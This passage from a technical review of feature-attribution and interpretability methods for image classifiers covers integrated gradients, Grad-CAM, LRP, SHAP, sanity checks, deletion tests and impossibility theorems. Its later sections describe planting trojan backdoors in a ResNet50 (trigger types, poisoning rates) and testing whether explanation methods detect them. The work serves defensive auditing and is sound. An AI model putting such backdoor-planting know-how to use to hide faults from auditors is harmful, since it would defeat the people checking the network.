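But the attribution depends on the baseline. If x′ = 1, the output is already 1 at the start of the line and the attribution is 0. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline, and advise checking that the network gives it a score near zero. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then 0 for black pixels, so a terrier's black nose gets an attribution of 0 however much the network relies on it.

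The flat part of the line adds nothing in the example, but in real networks the gradients there can be small and noisy, and they add up. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that these flat stretches can substantially change the map, and that leaving them out made the maps of ImageNet networks less noisy and more faithful.

### Grad-CAM, relevance propagation, SHAP and RISE

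Grad-CAM works with the channels of a late layer instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over all positions in channel k to get a weight αₖ, and then calculate

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where Aᵏ holds the channel's activations. Suppose a dog-face channel has weight 0.5 and a sofa-fabric channel −0.2. Where the dog-face channel has activation 6 and the other 0, the map is 3. Where the fabric channel has activation 5 and the dog-face channel 0, the sum is −1 and the map shows 0, so evidence against the class disappears. The map is also coarse. With a 7 × 7 layer and a 224-pixel image, each score covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. And *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that Grad-CAM has the same weakness as plain gradients when the output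 has flattened.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which VITAL uses to weight activations, can also trace a class score back to the pixels. Under the basic rule, if a neuron has relevance 6 (its share of the score) and its inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its activation, those inputs receive relevance 4 and 2. The total relevance should stay the same in every layer. According to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), LRP without its numerical safeguards reduces, for ReLU networks, to multiplying each input by its gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious fault if the map is meant to explain the function, but perhaps less serious if it is meant to explain how a particular network computes it.

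SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the first feature added changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1, so each gets ½. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". An image has too many pixels to try every order, so SHAP software usually hides pixels in groups and uses sampling.

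RISE needs no access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of the image many times and give each pixel the average class probability over the masks M that left it visible:

S(pixel) = E[f(image ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1]

Each mask is drawn on a small grid, enlarged smoothly and shifted at random, because hiding pixels independently can affect the network as adversarial examples do. An irrelevant pixel scores roughly the average probability over all masks rather than zero, so only differences between scores within a map are meaningful. In one photograph of several sheep, the maps showed that a ResNet50 had recognized the white sheep but mistaken the black one for a cow.

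### Randomizing the network

A map that explains what a network learned should change if the network forgets it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
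4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by Spearman's correlation.

They also randomized single layers. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same maps after the weights were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

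In the integrated gradients maps for the randomized Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the outline of the bird remains even when the gradients are meaningless. But the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Published maps often show only absolute values, which hides this drop.

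A method that passes the test on one network may not pass it on another. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the test on a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 photographs of apple leaves. After the classifier layer was randomized, the new map's correlation with the original was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad correlation rose to 0.81 when the next block was also randomized, and fell to 0.32 only when the randomization went deeper. Much of the SmoothGrad map therefore came from the structure of the photograph. By contrast, SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially in the label test by Adebayo and colleagues.

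*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient. A method that produced random noise from the network's weights would pass, since new weights would give new noise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes that randomizing from the top down has known shortcomings and uses the test only alongside others.

### Removing the highest-scored pixels

If an attribution map is right, hiding the pixels it scores highest should quickly lower the class probability. In the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels from the highest score to the lowest, plot the probability against the share removed, and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area indicates a better map. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area indicates a better map.

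The two tests can favour different methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these averages for ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

RISE is best at insertion and worst at deletion, and LRP is best at deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that a spread-out map helps insertion because a little of everything is restored early, while a sharp map helps deletion because the key region is destroyed first. The scores therefore partly measure how spread out or sharp a map is.

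A larger problem, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned, is that the probability may fall because the network was not trained on photographs with holes in them. It can also rise for the wrong reason. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored on a plain canvas, which a network may label a balloon. They therefore use blur for insertion. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

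In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, which addresses this problem by retraining. The researcher removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. Several common methods, including integrated gradients, were no better than random selection at identifying such pixels.

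However, the retrained network may use different features from the original. Suppose the original recognizes dogs by their faces alone, and the map correctly marks the faces. With the faces removed, the new network can learn to use legs and tails, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct map fails the test. ROAR therefore tests whether the removed pixels held information that was not available elsewhere. Deletion without retraining comes closer to testing what the original network used.

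*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests avoiding the dilemma by training the model on masked inputs. Its definition of faithfulness requires that the scores predict the effects of a set of interventions and that the model was trained with such interventions. This training is sensible for new models but doesn't help with a network already in use.

### Known relevant pixels

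Nobody knows which pixels of a real photograph a network relied on. The network may have identified a dog from the sofa it was lying on, so a box drawn around the dog isn't a reliable answer key for an attribution map. Researchers therefore build datasets in which only certain pixels can matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. Every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background can't reveal the class and a good map should mark the shape.

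This still leaves some doubt, because a network might tell triangles from circles by a single corner. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that such known answers are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, since a trained model may have learned something other than the ideal rule. In a handcrafted model, the researcher sets the weights and so knows what the model computes.

People can disagree about the correct attribution even when a benchmark defines which pixels are relevant. In one benchmark used by *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), some background pixels carry no direct information about the class but share noise with the pixels of the shape. In the simplest version, pixel 1 is in the shape and contains signal plus noise, while pixel 2 is in the background and contains only the same noise. A network that calculates pixel 1 minus pixel 2 recovers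 the signal perfectly, and its gradient is (1, −1). The benchmark counts only the shape as relevant, so it penalizes a method that correctly shows the network using pixel 2.

### Vision transformers and foundation models

Most of these methods date from the time of convolutional networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks, some newer and some older, using the same 1,000 photographs. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the same on every network.

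One of their measures, the Pointing Game, counts how often the highest-scored pixel lies inside a box around the object. Another measures what share of the map's total score lies on the object's exact outline. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, peak in box (chance 0.61) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
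| VarGrad, peak in box | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM, share on object (chance 0.18) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad, share on object | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM has a perfect score on Swin-B, but the third row shows that almost half its map is off the object. On EfficientViT, it fails on both measures. Nishankar and colleagues confirmed that this network has a 7 × 7 layer for Grad-CAM to use, and found that its activations were much flatter than Swin's. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), published a month later with the same lead author, instead attributes the failure to the absence of such a layer. The earlier explanation is more convincing because it is based on a measurement.

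A third measure, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of pixels and tests whether the pixels' attribution scores predict the change in output. Every average correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were no larger than chance would produce. *HiLRP* attributes such results to modern transformers being robust to masking, but the correlations were just as close to zero for ResNet-50, which is convolutional. A simpler explanation is that the test hid only 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image. Nishankar and colleagues used this default size and did not try others.

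Attention can be used to explain a transformer's predictions because it determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention rollout combines the attention of all layers by repeating R ← ½(A + I)R, where A is a layer's attention matrix and the identity matrix I represents the information each token keeps. On ViT-B/16, it was the most stable method when the image changed slightly, but its peak fell inside the box only 64% of the time, barely above chance. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a nearly flat map is stable whatever the network does. For models that combine images and text, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) cites earlier findings that attention from text to image is often unfaithful and can be manipulated without changing the predictions.

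LRP can fail even when its maps look right. *HiLRP* applied existing rules to five newer transformers, and the total relevance either collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over, yet the maps still peaked on the object. New rules for four basic operations prevented both failures, and also gave maps for CLIP's similarity between an image and a caption. The conserved total is better evidence for these rules than the reported Pointing Game score of 0.97 on EfficientViT, because the paper also found that a fixed blob in the centre of the image nearly always passes this test on photographs of large, centred objects.

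Two other tests compared methods by removing parts of the input. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed a vision transformer's 196 input patches one by one, first in descending and then in ascending order of score. The difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, where larger is better, was 0.27 for rollout, 0.34 for LRP, 0.37 for a method called AGCAM and 0.38 for the paper's own BiCAM. AGCAM was slightly better than BiCAM at finding the most important patches but worse at finding the least important ones. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested its own method, VTRACE, on a model that answers questions about images. VTRACE beat a version of LRP for transformers on insertion by 0.603 to 0.560 when the model's answer was correct, and by 0.591 to 0.572 when it was wrong. The maps worked about equally well on wrong answers, which is useful because those are the answers people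 most want explained.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that attribution maps from larger models were not consistently better at locating the object.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Go back to the one-input network at x = 2. Any complete method with a baseline of 0 has to give the input a score of f(2) − f(0) = 1. Three functions show how little this determines:

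- f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is flat at x = 2;
- g(x) = x/2 is rising there;
- h, which climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls with a slope of −1, is falling there.

All three go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so each gets a score of 1. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version for methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The user wants to decide which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature changes slightly, and may apply any rule to the scores. Let Spec be the rule's lowest chance of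 being right among models with the first behaviour, and Sens its lowest chance among models with the second. Then

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A person who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which is already as good as this allows.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

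Like the theorems about feature visualization, this one concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the effect. On three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) were all close to guessing. On tables of data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image test is harsh because it treats each pixel as a feature, while people read maps by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment doesn't show that reading maps by region fails as often.

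Many questions about single predictions can still be answered. The gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input, and all the methods are correct for linear models. A researcher with a specific question can also run the network on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels matters, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input. Testing whether the network would still output "terrier" without the sofa may take only one run, with the sofa replaced.

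Other theorems concern features that carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a dog's two ears are equally informative, one network may rely on the left and an equally good one on the right, so a faithful ranking has to change between the networks. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, so one way to avoid the conflict is to allow ties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves a limit for correlated features, along with a positive result for scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

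### A dog photograph and the dog-face unit

Suppose the map for the terrier on the sofa is bright over the dog's muzzle. It shows that this region influenced the prediction, but it would look the same whether the muzzle's shape, colour, texture or black nose mattered. Wan and colleagues distinguish explanations by location from explanations by concept, and an ordinary attribution map gives only the location.

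A synthesized image of the dog-face unit has the opposite limitation. Even if it accurately shows that the unit responds to a snout between two eyes, it doesn't show how much the unit affected the answer for this photograph. A strongly active unit can have little effect. Multiplying a unit's activation by the gradient of the "terrier" score with respect to that activation gives a rough estimate of its contribution. If the dog-face unit has activation 8 and gradient 0.1, it contributes about 0.8. A sofa-fabric unit with activation 5 and gradient 0.3 contributes more, about 1.5, although it is less active.

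An attribution map that highlights a muzzle and a feature visualization that looks like a snout can seem to confirm each other, even if the muzzle affected the prediction through a different unit, such as one that responds to fur. To connect the map to the visualization, a researcher has to trace the prediction through the visualized unit.

### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in the early 2020s, does this with LRP:

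1. Propagate relevance from the "terrier" score down to a chosen layer.
2. Keep the relevance of one unit and set that of all the others to zero.
3. Continue down to the pixels, which gives a map for that unit's part in the prediction.
4. Show it with images from the dataset on which the same unit was most relevant.

If the score is 10 and the dog-face unit receives 4, a fur unit 3 and a sofa unit 3, the method gives one map for each unit, whose values sum to that unit's share. The three maps add up to the ordinary LRP map. The researcher can then see that the muzzle mattered partly for its shape and partly for its fur.

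The last step chooses images by the unit's relevance instead of the usual activation, which leaves out images where the unit is highly active but later layers don't use it. A person still has to work out what the chosen images have in common and may misinterpret them, and a polysemantic unit still needs more than one description. The relevance scores are also only as reliable as the LRP rules used to compute them. On a transformer where relevance collapses to zero, the scores can't show how much each unit contributed to the prediction.

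### From many maps to a global account

A single map can't show whether the network uses the sofa in every photograph of a terrier or only in this one. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. The researcher computes LRP maps for many images of one class, shrinks them to a common size, clusters them by similarity, and then looks at a few examples from each cluster. In the best-known case, one cluster of horse photographs had its relevance in a corner, where the photographer's tag was, because the classifier had learned to recognize the tag.

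SpRAy sorts thousands of maps into a few groups, but a person still has to judge them. It works best when the suspicious evidence stays in the same position, such as a tag in the lower left corner, which gives neat clusters. A network that recognizes terriers by colour might produce maps that look just like those of a network that uses shape, because in both cases the relevance lies on the dog.

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group maps in a similar way, but for features with fixed meanings, such as the columns of a table. Their method, GAM, takes the absolute value of each score, scales the scores to add up to 1, and ranks the features. It measures the distance between two rankings σ and π as

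Σᵢ σ_w(i) π_w(i) (σ(i) − π(i))²

where σ(i) is feature i's rank and σ_w(i) its scaled score, so disagreements about important features count most. The method then picks K typical explanations and assigns every case to the nearest.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which only feature A was informative for some cases and only feature B for the rest. With an even split of 2,000 cases, GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047, and gave the right feature a weight of at least 0.93 in each. When A was informative for 75% of cases, GAM put 72% in A's group. A single average over all the cases would have hidden the two groups. But GAM takes absolute values, so a feature that counts for a diagnosis looks the same as one that counts equally against it. Ibrahim and colleagues also exclude raw pixels, because the same pixel may be part of an ear in one photograph and a cushion in another.

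### Do the maps help people?

In an early test by Selvaraju and colleagues, participants compared maps from a stronger and a weaker network that had made the same prediction, and Guided Grad-CAM helped them identify the stronger one. Yet Guided Grad-CAM is one of the methods whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. Both results can be right because the two networks in the human test had different architectures, and architecture can affect a map even if the learned weights don't affect it. Picking the better network from its maps is therefore weak evidence that people understood what it had learned.

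A more direct test is to ask people to predict the network's output. In 2022 Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues did this with more than 1,000 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied photographs with the network's outputs and, in most groups, attribution maps, then predicted its outputs for new photographs shown without maps. The researchers compared the accuracy of the groups that had seen maps with that of a group that had not.

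The maps helped people notice that a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, and helped with a classifier of leaves, whose strategy is hard for a non-expert to guess. They did not help on ImageNet photographs chosen to include many of the network's mistakes. Both results fit the fact that a map shows where the network found its evidence. That location is almost the whole explanation if the network uses the snow, but it adds nothing if the network confuses two kinds of fox and the map highlights the fox either way. Scores from automatic faithfulness tests were also a poor guide to which methods helped people, so a good deletion score can't replace a test with people.

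The same year, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported more worrying results in *HIVE*, which tested explanations including Grad-CAM on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust the network's answers even when the answers were wrong, and people could not reliably use the explanations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a lesion may feel more confident in the diagnosis, but a network can find the lesion and still misclassify it.

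## Testing the methods on a known fault

A researcher who doesn't know what is wrong with a network can't tell whether an explanation reveals the problem. One solution is to train a network with a known fault, hide the fault from the people who use the explanations, and count how many of them find it.

### Planting a fault

Suppose the fault is that a network labels any photograph containing a fork "cicada". A fair test has five steps:

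1. Choose a cue that people can recognize but would not guess from the class, and relabel some training photographs that contain it.
2. Confirm that the trained network relies on the cue.
3. Train a second network of the same design without the fault.
4. Give every explanation method the same data, the same number of images and the same time for tuning.
5. Ask people who don't know the fault to identify it, and give some of them no explanation. Include the fault-free network, so that false alarms count too.

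The second step matters because a network can ignore a planted cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure reliance with a spurious score. For a cue that goes with class j, it is

score = P(answer is j with the cue added | answer was not j without it)

If a network labels none of 200 photographs "cicada", but labels 180 of them "cicada" after someone adds a fork to each, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

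### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve faults in a ResNet50. They call them trojans, a term from computer security for a hidden link between a trigger and a wrong output. There were four of each kind:

- Patch trojans, where the trigger is a small picture pasted onto the photograph. A smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog".
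- Style trojans, where the trigger is a texture applied to the whole photograph. Elephant skin made it answer "ice cream".
- Natural-feature trojans, where the trigger is an object that was already in the photograph, such as the fork.

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class each. A green star made the network label a wallet an "orangutan" but was meant to have no effect on other objects. The researchers altered about one training photograph in 3,000 to plant each patch or style trojan, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, which someone without the original network would have had no reason to notice.

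The patch and style triggers worked on 82–100% of test photographs, but the natural-object triggers worked on only 31–43%, so the fork trojan would fall well short of the 0.85 threshold. It can still serve as a test, since real faults are often unreliable too.

### Attribution maps with the trigger in view

Casper and colleagues first tested attribution methods on an easy version of the task, in which every photograph contained the trigger. They pasted the patch triggers onto 100 photographs and computed attribution maps with 16 methods, for both the ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same trojans. They then correlated each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, using a plain edge detector as the baseline.

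Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method covers one region at a time and records how the output changes. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and LRP, were not.

The measure may somewhat understate the maps' accuracy, because the network may not need the whole patch. If the network recognizes the smiley from a quarter of its area, a map that marks exactly that quarter is correct. But because the patch covers 8.2% of the image, the map's correlation with the full mask would be only about 0.48. This doesn't explain why an edge detector does better than the maps.

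### Synthesizing the trigger

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that synthesize or search for the trigger. These methods don't need a photograph that contains the trigger, but the researchers supplied the class that the trojan produced. An engineer who suspected nothing would have to search all 1,000 classes.

Four of the nine methods were forms of feature visualization. Each targeted either the output unit for the class or ten inner units, and built the image either from Fourier coefficients or with a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

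The other methods search for something that changes the network's answer when added to a different photograph. TABOR, from security research, searches for a small overlay. An adversarial patch is a synthesized picture that changes the answer wherever it is pasted. Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) are patches made with an image generator, which keeps them closer to real objects. One version changes the generator's activations to make a single patch, and the other retrains the generator to produce many. SNAFUE starts from RFLA patches and picks real images that produce similar activations in the network.

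Each method made 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that best met its own objective. Casper and colleagues then showed these to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, one group per method and one that saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. These are the percentages who chose correctly, averaged here over the four trojans of each kind:

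| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualization, inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualization, class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
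| RFLA, single patch | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People shown images made with the standard Fourier method did no better than guessing. Changing only how the optimizer builds the image greatly improved their accuracy. For the smiley trojan, 12% of people answered correctly with Fourier images of the class output, and 97% did with CPPN images. Software problems may explain some of the failures, since the code for visualizing inner units sometimes produced plain grey images.

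A method that did well on average did not necessarily work on every fault, and no method worked on the style trojans. The two versions of RFLA are closely related, but 98% of people found the fork with one and only 1% with the other. This is a practical reason to use several methods, although people who saw all nine together scored only two points higher than those who saw the best single method, a difference well within the margin of error.

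Casper and colleagues also tried CLIP as the judge. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21% for every method, so an automated version of this test would have missed most of what people could see.

The guessing rate of 12.5% is not a proper baseline. TABOR's images looked like noise, but 45% of people who saw them picked the jellybean style correctly. Casper and colleagues suspect that, for some of the style trojans, the noise merely resembled the right option more than the others. The scores of 0 and 1% elsewhere also suggest that people with useless images did not choose at random. Showing people images made for a different trojan would be a better control than showing them no images, since the problem is partly how the noise looks. The questionnaire also had no question about a fault-free class, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

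Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution while needing less. It does need less, because an attribution map can highlight a smiley only if the photograph contains one. The evidence that it achieves more is weaker. The researchers scored the maps by correlation and the synthesized images by people's answers, so nobody has shown that people given maps of the triggered photographs would do worse. Those people might do better, since they could look at the photographs themselves.

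There is some evidence that synthesis also finds faults nobody planted. SNAFUE showed that pasting a cat into a photograph of a photocopier could make a ResNet-18 classify the photocopier as a printer. However, SNAFUE can find only what is in its collection of candidate images, and it sometimes misses some of those. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE ranked only two of them among its ten best images.

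### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that used the same network. In the first part, entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the twelve trojans, and 100 people judged them. The target was the earlier score of 49%. The report attributes that score to the best single method, but it came from all nine methods combined.

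Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of RFLA that retrains the generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. FEUD synthesizes a trigger, uses CLIP to describe it and redraws it with a diffusion model. TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures, and Prototype Generation is a form of feature visualization. The methods still could not reveal the style trojans.

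Prototype Generation found that ordinary feature visualization has trouble with this task because maximizing the class output tended to bring out the class's normal features and hide the trojan. For example, the image that most activates "cicada" presumably shows a cicada, even if a fork would also make the network predict "cicada". Switching to a different objective and adding a term for variety did not eliminate the problem.

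In the second part, entrants could use any method to find four secret natural-feature trojans. The triggers were spoons, carrots, chairs and potted plants, and they worked on 18–40% of photographs. Yun and colleagues and the entrant using TextCAVs found all four. The entrants using FEUD and Prototype Generation found three each, and an entrant using SNAFUE found one.

TextCAVs did much better in the hunt than in the survey. In the hunt, an expert could test a word, look at the result and try another, while the survey participants saw a fixed list of words. Both methods that found everything can also compare the faulty network with a clean one, so the task would be harder for anyone who has only the suspect network.

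### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the investigator knew that a fault existed and which class it affected. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when a user has no particular fault in mind. They used a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues. The networks classified hand X-rays by bone age, knee X-rays by severity of arthritis, or photographs of dogs by breed.

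They compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in this table marks only the tag, and the scores are for hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
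| Faulty network with tag, ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network with tag, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks, both with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and normal networks, both without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the X-ray, the faulty network's maps marked it. But the normal network's maps marked it almost as clearly, although that network didn't rely on it. A radiologist who saw the tag marked could easily reject a sound network. The maps worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

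The bottom row simulates a user who has only ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The results support that most clearly for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly differed between the two networks. The other methods gave quite different maps, with SSIM scores of 0.35–0.39. The fault could have caused these differences, or they could appear whenever someone trains a network twice. Comparing two normal networks would show which. Even if the fault did cause them, a user who doesn't know what the map should look like would find them hard to interpret.

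*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses this disagreement. It also compares explanations from faulty and normal networks and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues after all.

Concept methods have a similar limitation. TCAV trains a probe for a concept on example images and measures how moving the activations in the probe's direction would change a class score. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but when the tests covered only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty network's results looked like the normal network's.

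A map needs an input that contains the fault, a concept method needs someone to think of the concept, and the synthesis methods in these tests needed the name of the affected class. Synthesis probably has the easiest requirement to meet, because an engineer can go through a finite list of classes.

### Explanation utility and debugging utility

A score on any of these tests means little without knowing how people would have done unaided. Explanation utility can be defined as the gain in people's accuracy at predicting a network's behaviour:

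explanation utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In the experiment with partly covered photographs, for example, the explanation utility of the synthesized images was 7 points.

Debugging utility is the same difference for finding faults:

debugging utility = faults found with the explanation − faults found without it

with both terms as a share of attempts. The same subtraction for false alarms belongs beside it. Suppose 60 of 100 people with maps reject a faulty network, compared with 30 of 100 without maps. The debugging utility is 30 points. But if 35 people with maps also reject the normal network, compared with 10 without, false alarms have risen by 25 points. Most of the apparent gain is then general suspicion.

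Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with the necessary control. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned beforehand which cues might be a problem. Besides SmoothGrad and TCAV, the study included influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. These are the median answers:

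| Explanation | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: faulty network | Warned: normal network | Warned: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that was warned and saw TCAV rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that none of the methods is effective against an unsuspected cue. But among people with no warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV helped somewhat compared with the control. Each lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. Influence functions lowered both ratings, so they made people warier without helping them tell the networks apart.

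However, a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the network, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how large the shift was. The safest reading is that the explanations raised some doubt about the faulty network but did not lead people to reject it.

### From a feature to the output

Finding a fork unit does not prove that the network has a fork fault, because later layers might not use the unit's activation, even if it detects forks perfectly. Wan and colleagues distinguish explanations based on association from those based on intervention. An image of what activates a unit is evidence only of association. To connect the unit to the fault, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the output.

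Let z be the unit's activation on a photograph, and y(z) the score of the class when the rest of the network runs as usual. Then

removal effect = y(z) − y(0)

increase effect = y(2z) − y(z)

Take a photograph of a plate with a fork on it, which the network labels "cicada". Units A and B have the same top-activating images, all of forks. A has activation 4 and B has activation 6:

| Change | "Cicada" score | "Plate" score | Answer |
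|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | Cicada |
| A set to 0 | 3 | 5 | Plate |
| A doubled | 11 | 5 | Cicada |
| B set to 0 | 7 | 5 | Cicada |
| B doubled | 7 | 5 | Cicada |

Unit A has a removal effect of 4, and removing it corrects the answer. Unit B is more active, but its removal effect is 0. People would predict either unit's response equally well, so a forced-choice test can't show that only A is part of the fault.

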